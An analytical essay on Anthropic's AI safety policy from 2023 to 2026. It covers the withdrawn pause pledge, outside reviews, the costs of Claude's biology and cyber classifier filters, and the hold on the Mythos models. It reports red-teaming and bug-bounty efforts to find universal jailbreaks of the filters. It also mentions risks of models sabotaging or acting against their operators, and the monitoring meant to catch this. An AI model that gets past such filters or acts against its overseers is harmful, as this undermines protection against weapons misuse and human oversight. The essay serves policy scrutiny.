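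In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its AI research threshold into a lower one, for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, and a higher one, for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. These changes made the policy more precise and partly fulfilled Anthropic's 2023 promise to define tests for Level 4 before it trained a Level 3 model.

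Anthropic's revision of 14 May 2025 lowered the Level 3 security standard by changing only a footnote. The standard had explicitly not required protection against one kind of insider, highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The revision extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later, it released the first model that needed Level 3 security.

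### The May 2025 activation

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and activated its Level 3 protections the same day as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and similar weapons, but it could not rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at Level 2.

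The safeguards were ready when Opus 4 launched, and Anthropic reported no delay. In October 2024, seven months before the launch, it had described the four layers it was building: controls on who gets access, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a system for finding and fixing jailbreaks. The prediction that Level 3 might become relevant within a year or two was accurate, since Anthropic activated it 20 months after the first policy.

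This is the best evidence in the policy's history for the deadline claim. Anthropic foresaw a requirement, started work early and finished in time. But it might have built the same filters without the promise. It also did not say when Opus 4 would have been ready without the safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards were finished months early or just in time.

If Anthropic could not have met the old insider rule by 22 May, it avoided a delay partly by relaxing the rule. A more innocent explanation is that its lawyers and security staff clarified an ambiguous footnote when they had to certify compliance with it. Few organisations can stop a determined and skilled employee, and Anthropic's published plans did include measures against insiders, such as requiring several people to approve access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Still, an employee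 is one of the more obvious people to steal a model, and Anthropic changed the standard eight days before it applied, so the episode is weak evidence that the company would wait to meet a standard.

Anthropic deserves credit for how it handled the uncertainty about Opus 4. The original policy would have allowed it to decide that its tests were too cautious and write new ones, but it chose the stricter level instead. This choice would have been much harder, though, if the safeguards had been three months from completion. The activation shows that Anthropic would accept restrictions on its product when it was unsure, but not what it would have done if caution had meant missing a launch.

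The safeguards caused no reported delay, but the new filters blocked requests that Opus 4 would otherwise have answered, including some harmless ones.

### What changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. In its announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version dropped the general promise to pause training or delay release when protections were not ready.

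Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it had a significant lead over its rivals and also judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. A revision in April added that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which any company can do.

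Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish plans and reports. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its goals for safety work. Risk Reports estimate the danger from all the models it has deployed, whereas the earlier system focused on whether each new model crossed a threshold. The policy also provides for outside experts to review the reports. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission, has been able to request these reviews and has had to approve the reviewers.

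Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) illustrates how the plans work. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks, or ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters, at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. The programme pays people for the jailbreaks they find. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic was only moderately confident of success. It built an automated system, compared the results with those of its bounties, and declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

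The roadmap would not have required Anthropic to hold back a model if it had missed the target, so the early finish is a small piece of evidence that a company can meet safety deadlines without the threat of a pause. But this was only one goal, and Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind when it chose it. Without that threat, a company might be slower to finish, or even to set, a goal that would hurt its business.

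### Why Anthropic thought a lone pause would fail

Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risk that the company had hoped for. According to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), it argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose influence. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by the Indian news site Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

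The argument has some force. A company that falls far behind will have less to contribute to research on the most capable systems. If rivals really are more careless than Anthropic, the world might lose more from the company's absence at the frontier than it would gain from the pause.

Even so, the argument is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by five months and needs three more months to finish a safeguard, it can wait and still be ahead. If the safeguard needs two years, the lead will be gone long before it is finished. This is a reason to limit the promise, perhaps by capping the wait at a few months or at the length of the company's lead. The new appendix does something like this, but it leaves Anthropic to judge how far ahead it is and how serious the danger is.

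Every developer can also make the same argument. Most of them presumably think they are more responsible than their rivals, and if they all refuse to pause for this reason, nobody pauses. Anthropic's answer is that rules should bind everyone at once, which is why the new policy includes recommendations for the industry. Mowshowitz objected that if those recommendations describe what it takes to keep AI safe, any company that does less is not doing enough. Anthropic could reply that it would not be enough for one company to follow them alone either. Both points are correct, and together they imply that a voluntary policy cannot make AI as safe as Anthropic itself thinks necessary.

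The competition was hardly a surprise to Anthropic, which already had several strong rivals in 2023 and had considered in its first policy whether their behaviour should affect its own standards. To avoid a race to the bottom, it decided not to relax a model's safety level even if other companies' models were equally dangerous. The fact that other models pose a danger, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

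### Whether the promise went because it was about to bind

Critics suspected that Anthropic kept its promise for as long as doing so required little sacrifice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Many now expected it to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

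Saying that Anthropic broke its promise is a little too strong if it means that the company violated its policy while it was in force. The policy always allowed amendments, with board approval and after consultation with the Trust. Anthropic had also warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But in 2023 it wrote that it expected most changes to be incremental. It foresaw loosening the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A reader of that passage would not have expected Anthropic to withdraw the promise because of ordinary competition between companies.

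The timing of the rewrite looks bad because two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic had disclosed that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

But crossing that threshold would probably not have stopped a model. The main requirement was a written case identifying the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic was more or less prepared to meet this requirement, the nearest constraint it faced, because it had already published a similar document, a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

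The higher threshold was the more serious obstacle, and Anthropic reached a version of it within nine months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 for Anthropic's share offering, in which the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The old policy would have required Anthropic to have stronger protections or pause. Under the new one, it plans to record critical development work, watch for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, and carry out ambitious security research. It lists more demanding measures as recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

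The critics are right that Anthropic withdrew the promise before its hardest test, but it is less clear that Anthropic did so to avoid the test. A company learns what a safeguard involves as the threshold gets closer, so an honest revision would tend to come at about the same time as a self-serving one. No one can know what protections Anthropic would have had ready by November if it had still been under pressure from the promise.

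The episode casts more doubt on the claim that a deadline speeds up safety work than on Anthropic's sincerity. Level 3 called for filters and better security, which are hard to build, but a company can build them by hiring enough good people. But Anthropic wrote in 2023 that Level 4 might require solutions to unsolved research problems, such as looking inside a model to show that it is unlikely to behave catastrophically. More staff might not solve such a problem by any particular date. If managers expect to miss the deadline whatever they do, the threat of a pause gives them little reason to work faster and a strong reason to change the policy.

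GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest than to retain commitments it would not follow, but worried that others might use the change as an excuse. That possibility is awkward for believers in the race to the top, because companies that copy Anthropic when it adopts a safety practice may also copy it when it drops one.

### Amodei's defence

Amodei defended the policy in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's nine criticisms of Anthropic. One was that the new policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Another was that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document, its "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on how it uses models internally.

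According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. This fits his complaint in "The Adolescence of Technology" that lines drawn in advance had often looked silly later. The need for flexibility is a fair reason to let a company rewrite a badly designed test, but a much weaker reason to drop the principle that a company should wait when its protections are not ready, because that principle does not depend on any particular test.

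Most of Amodei's reply was about Anthropic's record. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he listed nine decisions that had made AI safer at a commercial cost, including keeping the Mythos models from general release for four months. He argued that the race to the top works far better when the company practising it is at the frontier, and that many of the things Calvin disliked followed from this strategy.

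Costly decisions are more convincing evidence than promises. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were substantial, though he thought other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. But these decisions address a slightly different criticism from the one Calvin made about the policy. They show that Anthropic's present leaders will sometimes give up money for safety. A binding rule is useful mainly because it also applies when they would rather not, and because it might stay in force after they leave.

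In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The 2023 policy set a lower threshold, requiring a pause if a test was failed and a safeguard was unfinished.

### Who decides whether Anthropic has met its own standard

Anthropic writes the thresholds, designs the tests, runs most of them and interprets the results. Critics object that a company with billions of dollars at stake should not do all four, and they can point to several examples in the policy's history. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own lapses and found the risk minimal, then lengthened the testing interval it had missed. In May 2025, it decided which insiders its security standard covered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including revised thresholds for AI research and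 for new biological and chemical weapons. It also includes a review, written by Claude, of one of its risk assessments.

None of this proves that Anthropic acted in bad faith. It knows its models better than anyone else, and several of its judgements, including the one on Opus 4, went against its commercial interests. Some of the most damaging facts about its compliance are public only because it disclosed them. But an outsider who sees Anthropic change a threshold can't tell whether it did so to correct a mistake or to accommodate its next model.

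The 2026 policy brought more outside review. The main reviewer has been METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Under its former name, ARC Evals, it developed the idea of responsible scaling policies and advised Anthropic on the first one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

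A second, more detailed review disagreed with part of Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much improvement as two years at the earlier pace, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain. Its August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

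A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader of the public report could not have known how close it was. With a margin that small, the result depends on what Anthropic chooses to measure and which earlier period it chooses for comparison. A pause promise tied to the number would have depended on those choices too.

METR published its review on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic filed its statement that it had met the threshold. The review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic instead cited its expectations about future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic also became more candid in its share filings over two weeks. In October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and in November it added that this had already occurred. A rule requiring the company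 to stop at the threshold would have been of limited use if it noticed the threshold only after passing it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate safety concern that also coincides with the company's commercial interest.

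Outsiders nevertheless know more about Anthropic's decisions than they did in 2023. METR was free to contradict the company in public but had no power to hold back a model. The 2023 policy at least committed Anthropic to pause after a bad result, though it left Anthropic to decide whether the result was bad.

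## What Claude's biological-weapons filters cost its users

The drawbacks of the filters that Anthropic switched on with Claude Opus 4 come after launch, when the filters block requests and use computing power. Anthropic has published more figures on both drawbacks than exist for most safeguards.

### How the filters work

Each filter is a classifier, a smaller AI model that reads a conversation and estimates whether it contains forbidden material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the design four months before Opus 4 came out. One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it and updates its estimate with every word or piece of a word. If the estimate passes a set level, the system cuts the answer off. Users read the text as it appears, so checking only the finished answer would be too late.

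Training starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed topics include high-school chemistry and common medications, and the forbidden ones include getting hold of restricted chemicals. An AI model that rarely refuses anything then writes many example questions and answers of both kinds. Software translates and rewords the examples so the classifier learns to recognise the subject and not just particular phrases. The researchers also add harmless questions from contractors. They found the list of allowed topics essential for limiting false positives, harmless requests that a filter blocks by mistake.

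The researchers did this work as part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The filters are therefore a fairly clear example of a written framework leading to a working safeguard, regardless of what later happened to the promise to pause.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's first prototype was deliberately strict. The company invited 405 people to attack it, offered them up to $15,000, and asked them to extract answers to ten dangerous questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that reliably gets detailed answers to most such questions. But the prototype refused many more requests than later versions did, so this result doesn't show how well a filter works at a refusal rate that customers will tolerate.

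Sharma and colleagues then trained a more lenient version of the classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests with attacks that were not in the classifiers' training data, Claude refused over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased the share of requests refused in ordinary traffic from Claude's website by 0.38 percentage points, or about four in every thousand, and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

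The researchers considered the system practical despite these drawbacks. But a year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same two drawbacks had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. Both papers come from Anthropic and share several authors.

The newer system saves computing power by running a simple classifier first. This classifier checks for signs of dangerous content in the internal numbers Claude produces as it writes, which requires almost no extra computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a larger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. The system then combines the two classifiers' scores to determine whether to block the exchange.

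| | 2025 system, from Sharma and colleagues | Older system, as Cunningham and colleagues measured it | New system, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 0.38 points more than without filters | 0.073% | 0.05% |
| Computing cost | 23.7% on top of running Claude | 100 (the baseline) | 3.5 |
| Resistance to attack | Over 95% of automated attempts refused | 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries | 1 serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |

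The 0.38% and 0.05% figures aren't directly comparable, because the two papers tested different classifiers on different models and traffic. In the fairer comparison within the 2026 paper, refusals fell by only about a third while the computing the filters required fell by 96.5%, so Anthropic benefited more than the people whose questions the filters blocked.

Scientists may have gained the least. The researchers say that the cheap first check, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. They had also built an intermediate version that refused only 0.036% of requests, fewer than the final system, but it cost about eight times as much to run and attackers found weaknesses in it more often.

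If the older system in the 2026 paper cost about as much as the one in the 2025 paper, the new filters would add less than 1% to the cost of running Claude. Amodei's figure from the same month was close to 5% for some models, perhaps because it included other filters still in use. The computing cost is now modest either way, but the false positives are harder to get rid of.

### Why rare dangers produce many false alarms

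Suppose Claude receives one million requests, ten of which are dangerous. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, close to the 2025 figure, would block about 4,000 harmless requests. Even if it also caught all ten dangerous ones, only about one in 400 blocked requests would be dangerous. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it would block about 500 harmless requests, and about one in 50 blocked requests would be dangerous.

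A filter can correctly allow 99.6% of harmless requests and still be wrong nearly every time it blocks something. This can happen even with a well-engineered filter, because harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by so much that a tiny error rate among them produces far more mistaken blocks than correct ones.

The developer can reduce false alarms by blocking only the most suspicious requests, but the filter will then miss more of the dangerous ones. Suppose the filter scores each request from 0 to 100, and ten requests are dangerous. Blocking everything above 90 might stop seven of the ten, along with 500 harmless requests. Lowering the threshold to 70 might stop nine, along with 4,000 harmless requests. The last dangerous request might look almost exactly like a question about vaccines, so that the developer has to lower the threshold to 40 to catch it, blocking 30,000 harmless requests,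 or 26,000 more than at 70.

*A Biosecurity Agent* (2025), an independent study, measured the same pattern by testing a filter for biological research at several levels of strictness. One setting caught 60% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. A stricter setting resisted jailbreaks better but wrongly flagged more harmless requests.

A developer can avoid this trade-off only by building a better classifier, one that separates the scores of vaccine questions and weapons questions more clearly. Cunningham and colleagues partly achieved this, since their final system blocked fewer requests than the older one and resisted attack better.

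Averages over all traffic also don't show which users get the false alarms. If 10,000 of the million requests are about biology, and all 4,000 false alarms fall among them, the average user loses 0.4% of requests, but someone who asks only about biology loses 40%. At the lower rate of 0.05%, the biologist still loses 5%. The real concentration is probably less extreme, and Anthropic's two papers don't give refusal rates by profession, but a virologist could still be refused far more often than a programmer.

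Whether 4,000 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm each one does. If a blocked request means that a student has to look something up elsewhere, a developer should accept a great many false alarms to prevent a small chance of mass death. The decision is harder if the request comes from someone developing a treatment.

### Launching with biology blocked

The 2025 and early 2026 figures describe filters on less dangerous models. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. The company's tests suggested that the model could give someone making a biological weapon help they could not find anywhere else. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When the filter blocked a request,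 the system passed it to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so users could often still get an answer, though not from Fable 5.

Anthropic blocked so much because biology is "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge can be used to help people or harm them. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A person with bad intentions can present a dangerous task as ordinary research, so a filter that has to block such requests will also block many from legitimate researchers.

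Anthropic could have held the model back until it had more precise filters, but it estimated that this would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It chose to release the model on time with a crude filter and to improve the filter afterwards.

How long people waited depended on what they wanted the model for. Someone who wanted Fable 5 for writing office reports didn't have to wait for better biology filters. A nursing student who wanted help with physiology had to wait about two months, until August. A chemist working on new drugs was still waiting after that.

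The episode supports the claim that safeguards speed up beneficial deployment if Anthropic would otherwise have kept Fable 5 from everyone. The crude filter would then have brought the model to most people weeks or months earlier, and biologists would have lost nothing, because they would have been waiting anyway. But if Anthropic would otherwise have released the model with no biology filters, the safeguard did not speed up the release, and biologists lost a great deal. The company's account assumes the first alternative, which is plausible given what its tests found, though a less careful developer might have released the model without the filters.

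By August, Anthropic had rewritten the constitution to spell out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model.

Most of the improvement was in everyday health and education, such as understanding symptoms or interpreting lab results, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. Anthropic continued to block requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. As a safety margin, it also blocked requests that were very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones.

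The improvement took only several weeks, which suggests that many of the false positives at launch came from a shortage of time rather than the difficulty of the problem. It also shows that a company may keep improving a safeguard when no release depends on it, though annoyed customers were presumably part of the reason. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the overblocking had become a running joke and that some harmless sessions had stopped mid-task. Even after the update, one observer joked that the model still refused to answer basic questions about human reproduction.

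### What biologists lost

In October 2026, Amodei included the biology filters in a list of his company's costly safety decisions. According to Constantin, he said that they were strict enough for biologists to joke about them and that rivals sometimes used them as a selling point against Anthropic. He was describing embarrassment and lost sales for Anthropic, but the public may lose more if researchers make discoveries later than they would have with the best model.

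Nobody has measured what users lose to the filters, but some early results suggest how much biologists might gain from unfiltered access. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) described tests of Mythos, Anthropic's model class for vetted users. General biologists working with Mythos matched the scores of specialists, and completed an analysis in 16 hours that would have taken an estimated 72.5 working days. Protein-design tasks went about ten times faster. In blind comparisons between systems, molecular biologists preferred Mythos's hypotheses about 80% of the time.

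These results are impressive, but they can't simply be counted as lost cures, because experiments and trials would still take time. Researchers whose requests the filter blocked could also use Opus 5 or a rival's model, so they lost Fable 5's advantage over the next best tool.

A small test from September gives some idea of that difference. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher described giving several models the same question about a chemical method for removing human DNA from patient samples, which makes it easier to find the microbes causing an infection. The researcher's colleague Joshua Quick, an expert in the technique, wrote the question and graded the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 scored 75% and cost $2.15. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run, scored 85% and cost $0.05.

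The test used one question and one grader, so it can't establish which model is best at biology. It does show that a harmless clinical question could still set off the filter in September. The refusal cost about half as much as DeepSeek's complete answer. The researcher also complained that Claude's filters were erratic. In a single week, Opus had refused to explain a basic term from DNA analysis but had freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Erratic blocking is especially troublesome for a laboratory, which can't plan around it as it could around a firm rule.

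The refusal by Opus 5.5 also suggests that filters may tighten again as models improve. According to the on-screen message, the model was more capable than its predecessors and so had stronger safeguards. Researchers who had relied on Opus-class models because they could not use Fable 5 for professional biology now found the newest Opus harder to use as well. The January 2026 figures on false positives therefore don't show that filters steadily become less disruptive to users. Better engineering reduces false alarms on a given model, but Anthropic has reason to block more when a model is more dangerous.

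The filters and other monitoring may also have prevented attacks, a benefit to weigh against these losses. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counted five such cases and pointed out that no law required Anthropic to act.

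Research that could support a weapon may have a peaceful purpose, so the five cases can't be counted as five prevented attacks. Still, if even one was a real weapons project, stopping it could easily justify irritating thousands of biologists. The cases also weigh against exempting scientists from the filters, since the people Anthropic blocked were scientists.

### Access for vetted researchers

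Anthropic's main answer to professional biologists' complaints is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets researchers who pass its checks use Claude models with filters that permit more biological work. In terms of the invented example, the programme changes the population that the filter screens. If vetting removes nearly all the dangerous users from a group, the developer can allow that group's suspicious-looking requests without adding much risk. This avoids some false alarms that even a better classifier couldn't, because some peaceful and hostile requests are word for word the same.

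Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published on 27 August 2026, said the company was working with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants and expected to increase access soon, but it gave no number. On the same day, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. These were ordinary subscriptions, which did not lift the restrictions on biology and chemistry, so the figure does not show how many researchers the verification programme had reached.

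By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* described that model as available to vetted life scientists, who could apply through the programme, though the company still spoke of "a set of vetted organizations". A large pharmaceutical company can probably assign somebody to handle the application, but a small laboratory or a graduate student may find it harder. Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, which could deter a company with valuable secrets. Anthropic has been developing a system that would instead monitor data stored by the customer.

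The safeguard stops blocking researchers once they are admitted to the programme, which involves a wait followed by some paperwork and monitoring, but it still blocks everyone else. Without figures on applications, approvals and waiting times, outsiders can't tell which group is larger, though the programme was clearly small in August.

### Whether safety makes the model itself less able

Filters are separate from the model and don't change its abilities. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have long worried that this training makes it worse at other things, a loss they call the "alignment tax".

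The early evidence was mixed. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in 2022, using people's ratings of its answers, the model got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the original type of training. Anthropic found that year that similar training made small models worse but left larger ones as good as before, or better. This encouraged the view that the loss would disappear as models grew.

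Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, reopened the question. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that training models to refuse harmful requests after they had learned to reason made them safer but worse at reasoning problems. *SafeChain* (Jiang et al., 2025) used training examples in which the model reasons its way to a safe answer. This improved safety and largely preserved performance in mathematics and programming.

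The difference probably comes from the training examples. A model that sees many short, flat refusals may learn to think less in general, whereas examples with full reasoning let it keep the habit. Both groups worked with open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they added safety training at the end. A large developer can combine safety training with the rest of training and correct any loss it notices. The loss therefore seems real for some methods, but much of it seems avoidable, and these experiments can't show how much remains in a model like Claude.

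SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score lower on biology tests than older ones from the same family because their safeguards refuse risky tasks. A refusal counts as a wrong answer even if the model could have solved the problem, so the lower scores can easily be mistaken for an alignment tax. SecureBio found that biological ability was rising overall, even with the refusals counted.

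Anthropic's latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them separates the effect of filters from that of training unusually well. On a benchmark of research tasks across the sciences, Anthropic reported 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable, so Fable's stricter filters lowered the score by less than one percentage point. Anthropic published a score of 85.1% for Mythos but none for Fable on designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, a task much closer to drug development.

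Anthropic has launched a model that can do biologists' work, and its biology filters did not change the launch date. But Anthropic still blocks biologists outside the verification programme from using much of what the model can do.

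## The four-month hold on Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic waited until it had cybersecurity filters before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but it did not wait for precise biology filters. Its staff had been using a model with similar abilities since February. About 50 organisations got access to that model in April, and ordinary customers had nothing comparable until Fable 5. Amodei describes this as a four-month delay and lists it among the decisions that cost his company the most.

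### From February to June

Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that it was unlikely to damage the company's own systems before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic had never done such a check before. Staff began using an early version on 24 February.

Testers soon found that Mythos Preview could discover "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. It could also write exploits, code that uses such flaws to break into a system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a test in which models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 71% of attempts, compared with about 9% for Claude Opus 4.8,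 which Anthropic released later for general use. The test left out some of Firefox's normal defences, so these figures overstate the danger to an ordinary user. In another test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the partner programme for cyberdefence that the company set up instead. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Breakthrough*, it planned to introduce new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model and eventually to release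 Mythos-class models at scale. It could therefore test the safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Fable's cyber filters have the same two-stage design as the biological filters. When they blocked a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two new models reports that the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a software exploitation benchmark. In a bug bounty, outsiders attacked the filters for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing.

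### Whether the policy required the hold

In a footnote to the April system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that act against the organisations using them, and AI that dramatically speeds up research. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk remained low overall, and that the risk from new kinds of biological weapon would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. It dealt with cyberattacks in a separate chapter, where it wrote that it had "elected to restrict access". Anthropic's risk report on the model covers the risk that Mythos Preview might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from the inside, but not the risk that criminals might use it to break into another organisation's systems.

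Anthropic's other document, its frontier compliance framework, does cover cyberattacks. A model in the lower of its two tiers can give meaningful help with known methods of attack but still needs people to carry out a large operation. A model in the upper tier can run entire operations by itself and invent new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier and said it had "chosen" to add the cyber filters because the model did so well on its tests. Mythos Preview scored slightly worse on most of those tests, so it presumably belonged in the lower tier too.

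Anthropic's two documents would apparently have allowed it to release Mythos Preview in April with much lighter protection against cyberattacks. One document had no threshold for the danger that worried the company most, and the other had a threshold that the model didn't reach. An if-then commitment is only useful if the developer has foreseen the danger and put the threshold in the right place. Managers noticed the problem and acted anyway, so the hold is evidence for the company's judgement rather than for its written frameworks.

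The frameworks may still have helped indirectly. Anthropic modelled the cyber filters on its biological ones, which it had built to meet its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company without that earlier work might have needed more than four months, or might have released the model without filters.

The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a much more capable model changed its assessment of risk. A critical post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the company missed the deadline. If that is right, Anthropic was late with a required document while taking the much more expensive precaution of holding the models back, which the policy did not require.

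Anthropic staff got the early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, the same day the company published its rewritten policy, which dropped the old promise to pause. The old promise probably would not have kept the model off the market because of its hacking skills, since the thresholds Anthropic had added by 2025 were about weapons and AI research. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the company dropped the promise to make way for the model. Anthropic then held the model back for longer than it had reported holding back any model under the old policy.

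### How long the hold lasted

Amodei's four months run from February, when the company first had the model, to June. Fable 5 was released 15 weeks after the model's first internal use. Missing safeguards did not cause all of that delay, because the February version was an early one and every launch takes some preparation. By 7 April the model was good enough to give to partners, and the general release came nine weeks later. A fair estimate is therefore that the missing safeguards kept Mythos-level abilities from ordinary customers for between nine and 15 weeks.

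Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, which complicates even this estimate. Fable 5 is a newer model that costs less than half as much to use. If Anthropic finished Fable 5 only in late May, the company released it with almost no delay, and the nine-week delay applies only to Mythos Preview, which most people never got to use.

The hold ended abruptly. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed. It released Fable 5 a week later. Testers had been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks by then, so Anthropic probably meant that it had not finished them. But it had also written on 2 June that the safeguards had to be both strong and precise, and the ones it launched were strong but not precise. Anthropic acknowledged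 at the launch that it had tuned them conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Fortune (2026) that it wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could".

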